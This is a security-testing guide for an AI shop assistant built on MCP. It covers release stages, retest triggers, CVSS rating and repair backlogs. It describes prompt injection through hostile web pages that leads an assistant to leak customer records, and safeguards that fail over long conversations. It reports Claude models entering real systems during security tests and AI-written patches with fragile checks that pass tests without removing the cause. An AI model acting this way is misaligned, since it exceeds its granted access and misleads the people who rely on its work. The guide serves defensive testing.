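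The summary in Microsoft's toolkit mapping lists 7 of the 10 MCP risks as fully covered, and the page carries a prominent warning that this is an internal self-assessment, not an audit. A table by programming language on the same page gives the Python package strong coverage of only 4 risks. None of the five languages has strong coverage of command injection, which the summary marks as covered. Microsoft explains that the summary also counts proxies and other services outside the packages, so a developer who installs only the Python package gets less protection than "7 of 10" suggests.

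"Covered" also means only that a component exists for the purpose. For file access, the toolkit's gateway blocks inputs that contain `../`, a common way to reach files outside a folder. The page doesn't show whether the gateway would also block a request that gives the forbidden file's full path, which contains no `../`. The tester can check this in a minute by requesting the planted file from the earlier tests by its full path.

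The shop can benefit from a checklist without rewarding paperwork if it refuses to accept a bare "yes". Each answer needs a link to a dated test result for the version now running, and the reviewer repeats a few of those tests, choosing them without notice. If the developers can't produce a result, the answer is "untested", even when everyone is confident the control works.

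## Placing the tests in development, release and operation

A test result applies to one version of the product, and the shop may change its assistant several times a week. The tests therefore have to run as part of the process that produces each version. Most shops that write their own software already have much of that process, including code reviews, automated builds and someone on call, so they can add AI-specific work to each stage.

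| Stage | AI-specific addition | Responsible team | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | The access matrix, and the paths from outside text to private data and actions | Product owner, with the security team | Dated matrix with the name of the person who decided each row |
| Code review | Prompts, tool definitions and permission files | A developer who didn't write the change | Approved change, with a reason for each new permission |
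| Build checks | Direct calls from the matrix, with no model involved | Developers | Results stored with the build number |
| Pre-release testing | Hostile-content trials and normal tasks | Security team or an outside tester | Success counts, model version and settings |
| Supplier assessment | Notice of changes to models and tools, and repair times | Purchasing, with the security team | Contract terms and a security contact |
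| Monitoring | Unusual sequences of tool calls | Operations | Each alert, who answered it and when |
| Incident response | The full conversation and the tool definitions in use | A named incident lead | Timeline, cause and a new test |

### From design to build

At the design stage, developers don't start on a new tool until someone has filled in its row of the access matrix. Questions take the least work to settle at this stage, as Blueinfy found with its questionnaires.

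Code review has to include text that isn't code, especially prompts and tool descriptions, since they steer the model. The reviewer also rejects code that takes a customer ID from the tool's arguments, even if every test passes.

Reviews don't help if someone can change the live product without going through them. Microsoft says in a post that an agent built in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, can't change its own logic or add a tool until someone republishes it. The post promotes the product and gives no results, but the rule is easy to copy. The tester checks it by using the assistant's credentials to try to edit the system prompt and tool list in the test copy.

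The matrix calls fit easily into automated builds, but scanner results need more care. Padilla's program Corvus writes its findings in SARIF, a standard format for results from analysis tools, so a team can view them alongside those from its existing scanners. The file includes findings with a confidence score of 40 or more, but the manual check starts at 70, so nobody examines findings that score at least 40 but below 70. The shop should either assign these to a named person or raise the file's cut-off.

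### Suppliers, monitoring and incidents

Looking up a supplier's product in a vulnerability database misses flaws that researchers have reported only in private. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the cybersecurity firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around MCP. Fixes were available for the five flaws that the firm had made public, but not yet for many of those it had reported privately. The firm also got past security checks in software from Amazon Web Services, so products from large suppliers should be tested too.

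Small suppliers vary even more. Some of the maintainers Padilla contacted fixed a flaw within 24 hours, others didn't answer for weeks, and some had abandoned code that was still running in public. Before adopting a server, the shop can send a question to the server's security contact and see how long the answer takes.

Monitoring covers real conversations, which differ from any set of tests. For the shop assistant, useful alerts include several consecutive requests for forbidden order numbers made with one customer's token, and a customer search followed by an email to a new address. The shop can also plant a dummy customer record in the live system. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open it, so any access warrants a call to the person on duty. OWASP advises checking that an agent under attack can't suppress or alter its logs, so the tester tries to delete a log entry with each of the product's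 credentials.

An assistant that can send email can find a record and send it out within seconds. Microsoft's example is too hopeful for such an assistant, because it assumes that staff will notice an agent has opened a sensitive document, investigate, and restrict or disable the agent "before any impact occurs". An alert can limit how many records leave, but the rule on recipients has to prevent the first one from being sent.

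An incident report should record what the model did as well as which control failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this kind of analysis for incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during security tests. The company attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two problems in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. One incident came from the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access, so fixing the misconfigured network behind the others would not have prevented it.

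To replay an incident, the shop needs the model version, the prompt, the tool definitions and any text the assistant retrieved. Once the team understands the cause, a developer turns the incident into a permanent test.

### Maturity models

Two maturity models can help an organisation see which of these stages it neglects. OWASP's Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM) scores 15 practices from 0 to 3. In SAMM, the matrix tests belong under requirements-driven testing, the supplier questions under security requirements, and the repair queue under defect management. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) records what a group of companies do, so an organisation can compare itself with them.

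SAMM is more useful for planning the next improvement because it describes what each level involves. BSIMM is better evidence for a manager who doubts that other companies pay for this work. With either model, the shop should assess the assistant's team separately, because a company-wide score may not reflect the practices of a team that works outside the normal process.

### The test schedule

| When | Tests | Reason for the timing |
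|---|---|---|
| Every change | Compare permissions and tool definitions with the approved record | Takes seconds and identifies the exact change |
| Every build | All 33 access-matrix tests, and tokens with one fault each | Should give the same result every time |
| Every day, on the live system | Compare live tool definitions, repeat some saved calls | Suppliers can change things between the shop's builds |
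| Before each release | Repeated hostile-content trials and the full set of normal tasks | Results depend on the model, and each trial costs money |
| After a major change, and at least once a year | Manual testing by someone who didn't build the product | Can find faults that nobody has written a test for |
| Twice a year | Revoke a key, disable a tool and rehearse an incident | Staff and systems change |

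The hostile-content trials are the most expensive tests. Running 299 trials on each of the shop's 40 dangerous paths takes 11,960 runs. If each run takes 30 seconds and costs 10 cents, the full set costs about $1,200 and takes about 100 hours, or 5 hours with 20 copies of the product running in parallel. Running the full set is reasonable before a release but not for every build.

Some of the trials should be long conversations. OWASP warns that resistance to a single message doesn't predict resistance over a session, and that a safeguard may fail by the tenth turn.

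### Changes that trigger a retest

The team doesn't need to run every release test when a developer has only changed the colour of a button. A list of which changes require which tests saves the team from arguing about each case.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or model setting | Hostile-content trials, normal tasks |
| New system prompt | Hostile-content trials, normal tasks |
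| New tool or changed definition | The tool's fault tests, its row in the matrix, every dangerous path through it |
| Wider scope, role or database grant | The count of excess permissions, the forbidden operations, any newly opened path |
| New supplier, or a new version of a supplier's server | Login tests, tool definitions, fault tests |
| New data source | Hostile text planted in the source, ownership checks on its records |
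| New kind of caller, such as warehouse staff | A new column in the matrix |
| New version of MCP or its software kits | Login and session tests |
| An incident or a newly published attack | A test that reproduces it |

A new model can change anything that depends on the model's choices, but it doesn't affect the direct matrix calls, which don't involve a model. A provider may update a model without changing its name, so the shop should request a specific dated version where the provider offers one. Otherwise, running a small set of hostile texts and normal tasks every day gives some warning of a change.

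OWASP recommends checking that a deleted or newly restricted document also disappears from search indexes and caches. To check this, the tester deletes a dummy record and then searches for its unique phrase as each caller.

### Confirming a finding

A second person should repeat each finding from a clean start before it enters the repair queue. They should compare the result with the matrix, in case the first tester used a support worker's token by mistake. The German site KIberblick, in *Glasswing* (2026), treats a report without a reproducible demonstration as a candidate rather than a vulnerability.

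The reviewer also looks for other reports with the same cause. If the order server does not check who owns an order, a scanner may report the lookup, the export and the blank search as separate faults. One repair may fix all three, but each needs its own retest.

### Rating the order fault

Suppose the tester has confirmed that customer A can read customer B's order.

| Question | Answer | Effect on the rating |
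|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the fault? | Anyone on the internet | Raises it |
| What access does an attacker need? | A customer account, which is free | Lowers it slightly |
| What data does it expose? | Names, addresses and purchases in every order, because order numbers run in sequence | Raises it |
| What actions does it allow? | Reading only | Lowers it |
| Can the shop reverse the harm? | No, because nobody can recall copied data | Raises it |

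If the shop has 200,000 orders, a script that requests one a second can copy them all in less than two and a half days. The shop should rate the fault high, even though it doesn't let an attacker change anything. Long random order numbers would make the fault less urgent, since A would first have to learn a number, but it would still need repair.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a set of standard answers into a score from 0 to 10. Under version 3.1, the order fault has these answers:

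`AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N`

The attack works over the network, has low complexity, needs an ordinary account and requires no help from another user. It has a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. Its CVSS score is 6.5, or "medium". The shop can use the optional environmental part of CVSS to mark confidentiality as especially important, which raises the score to 8.3, or "high".

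CVSS works best for a flaw in a component that many organisations use, such as a published MCP server, because everyone can compare the same answers. It works less well for a whole product, because the base score doesn't depend on how many customers a fault affects or whether the shop can undo the damage. Version 4.0 has optional labels for recovery and for whether an attacker can automate the attack, but they don't change the score.

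The score also reflects only roughly how often a prompt injection succeeds. An attacker needs no account to make the support worker's assistant send out records through a hostile web page, but the worker must ask for a summary. If the tester counts only the loss of confidentiality and keeps the other answers the same, this attack also scores 6.5. Setting the complexity to high lowers the score to 5.3. There is no setting between low and high, so an attack that works nine times in ten and one that works once in a thousand can get the same score.

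OWASP suggests rating findings in agents by how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect lasts into later sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it. A report on the shop assistant should include the CVSS answers for comparison and these factors for the shop's own decision.

The shop should treat a program's severity rating as a draft. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compares ratings for flaws that Anthropic's Claude models found in open-source software. Among flaws with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the software's maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity concludes that Claude overestimates severity. He is probably right, because maintainers know whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, though they may also prefer lower ratings for their own software.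 The public record leaves out the CVSS answers behind the scores, so readers can't see where the two disagreed. The shop should save those answers with each score.

### Release rules and accepted risks

The shop should decide which results block a release before anyone is waiting for one.

| Result | Decision | Who may accept the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden call in the matrix succeeds | Block | Nobody |
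| A fixed rule lets a hostile call through | Block | Nobody |
| A required test didn't run | Block | Head of security, for up to 7 days |
| An attack succeeds more often than the agreed limit | Block, or release with the affected tool switched off | Nobody while the tool is on |
| The assistant completes fewer normal tasks than before | Product owner decides | Product owner |
| The product holds a spare permission that no tool can reach | Release with a repair date | Product owner, for up to 30 days |
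| The model attempts a hostile call and the rule stops it | Release and record the rate | No acceptance needed |

These time limits are examples. The person who accepts a risk should be answerable for any resulting loss, and shouldn't be the developer whose deadline depends on the decision. The record gives the reason, any temporary protection and the expiry date. The acceptance ends early if one of the retest triggers affects the same part of the product. Renewing it requires new evidence and a new signature.

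OWASP allows an owner to take detection into account, so the owner may accept an attack that succeeds but sets off an alert if the response limits the harm. This can work for a refund that the payment company holds until the next day, but not for an email containing customer records, which nobody can recall. OWASP also recommends keeping accepted attacks on file in case circumstances change. The shop can rerun them before each release to see whether they have become more successful.

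Blocking every faulty release can leave customers worse off. If a new version repairs the order fault but still contains an older, less serious one, holding it back keeps both faults in the live system. The rule should therefore require comparing each new version with the one it replaces, and the head of security can approve an exception when the new version is clearly safer.

### Retesting a repair

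To retest the order fault, the tester repeats the three requests that exposed it, then tries other routes to the same record, such as a blank search or an export job. The tester also checks that the support worker can still read both customers' orders. If the repair was for prompt injection, the tester repeats the original attack text in fresh conversations, tries new attack texts and reruns the normal tasks.

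AI-written patches show why the extra routes matter. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious and complex vulnerabilities. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known route to the fault and didn't wrongly change the software's behaviour. Both models had a low success rate. Their patches often closed only some of the routes, or added fragile checks that passed the tests without removing the cause.

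The six vulnerabilities were difficult, so a model would probably do better at adding an ownership condition to one query. Still, whoever writes the repair, human or model, shouldn't see all the retests in advance. The tester can hold back a few routes and run them only once the repair is ready.

The tester also has to check the version on the live server, because a developer may close a ticket when the code is ready, days before customers get the fix.

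### The repair backlog

Testing can produce more work for other people than they can keep up with, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows. The project began in April 2026 and gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos model to find software flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and lists many of the findings in a public ledger.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is a critical review of that ledger by Garrity of VulnCheck, the security firm that published it. On 2 November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed. The review counted 4,866 reports still open with maintainers, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. In the eight weeks since Garrity's previous check, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and marked only 15 more as fixed. Garrity calls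 this "a staggering failure" and says that Anthropic is shifting the work of checking reports onto maintainers.

Anthropic hadn't responded to Poireault by the time of publication. Its dashboard, Anthropic (2026), dates from a week before the review and lists 629 flaws as patched. KIberblick explains that the 217 are only those whose ledger status is "fixed". Garrity's September article gave the dashboard's count at that time as 421. By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched 208 more flaws in about two months, compared with 15 in the ledger.

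Garrity also seems to have misread the ledger's 1,670 duplicates as a sign that other people found and repaired the flaws while Anthropic delayed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the duplicates show that the scanner often reported the same bug more than once.

The main criticism still holds, because reports are arriving much faster than repairs. Openwall (2026) quotes the dashboard's May figures, which allow a comparison.

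| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one almost tripled. Over those five months, maintainers received between six and seven new reports for every patch they released. At that rate of patching, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if no new reports arrived.

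Not all of the 4,458 reports describe real flaws, and 3,225 went to maintainers without an independent check. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed 6, all of low severity. One project is a small sample, but its maintainers had to spend time on the wrong reports as well as the correct ones.

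Anthropic acknowledges in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings. In another announcement that day, Anthropic (2026) says that finding vulnerabilities is easier than ever but that the project hasn't yet reduced cyber risk enough.

Companies that repair their own code seem to do better. Anthropic reported earlier in the project that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a similar effort inside Anthropic. These figures don't show how serious the flaws were or how many remain. VulnCheck said in June that companies' product security teams were also overwhelmed with reports.

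The shop can work out in advance whether it will have the same problem. Suppose its developers can repair and retest 8 faults a month, and a new scanner finds 20 real ones a month. After a year, 144 faults will be unrepaired. If the scanner also raises 40 false alarms a month and each takes an hour to reject, someone will spend a working week each month rejecting them before any repair begins.

The budget for a new scanner should include time to check its findings and repair faults. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the guide to the company's free scanning service, says the service is for projects that already keep up with confirmed serious reports. A product team can apply the same condition to its own scanning. It can start by scanning only changed code, merge duplicates automatically, and expand the scan when the queue is short. Managers should track the age of the oldest serious fault and the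 number of repairs each month, because the number of findings can rise without the product becoming safer.

Postponing all scanning until there is more staff would be a mistake, because other people can find the same faults. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that Anthropic will shorten its disclosure deadline in 2027 as AI makes rediscovery more likely. A shop that relies on open-source servers will then have less time to install a patch before the details become public.

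A team that can't repair a serious fault quickly can usually remove the access that makes it dangerous. If repairing the ownership check will take a week, the shop can switch off order lookups for customers the same afternoon and have support workers answer questions about orders until the repair passes its retest.
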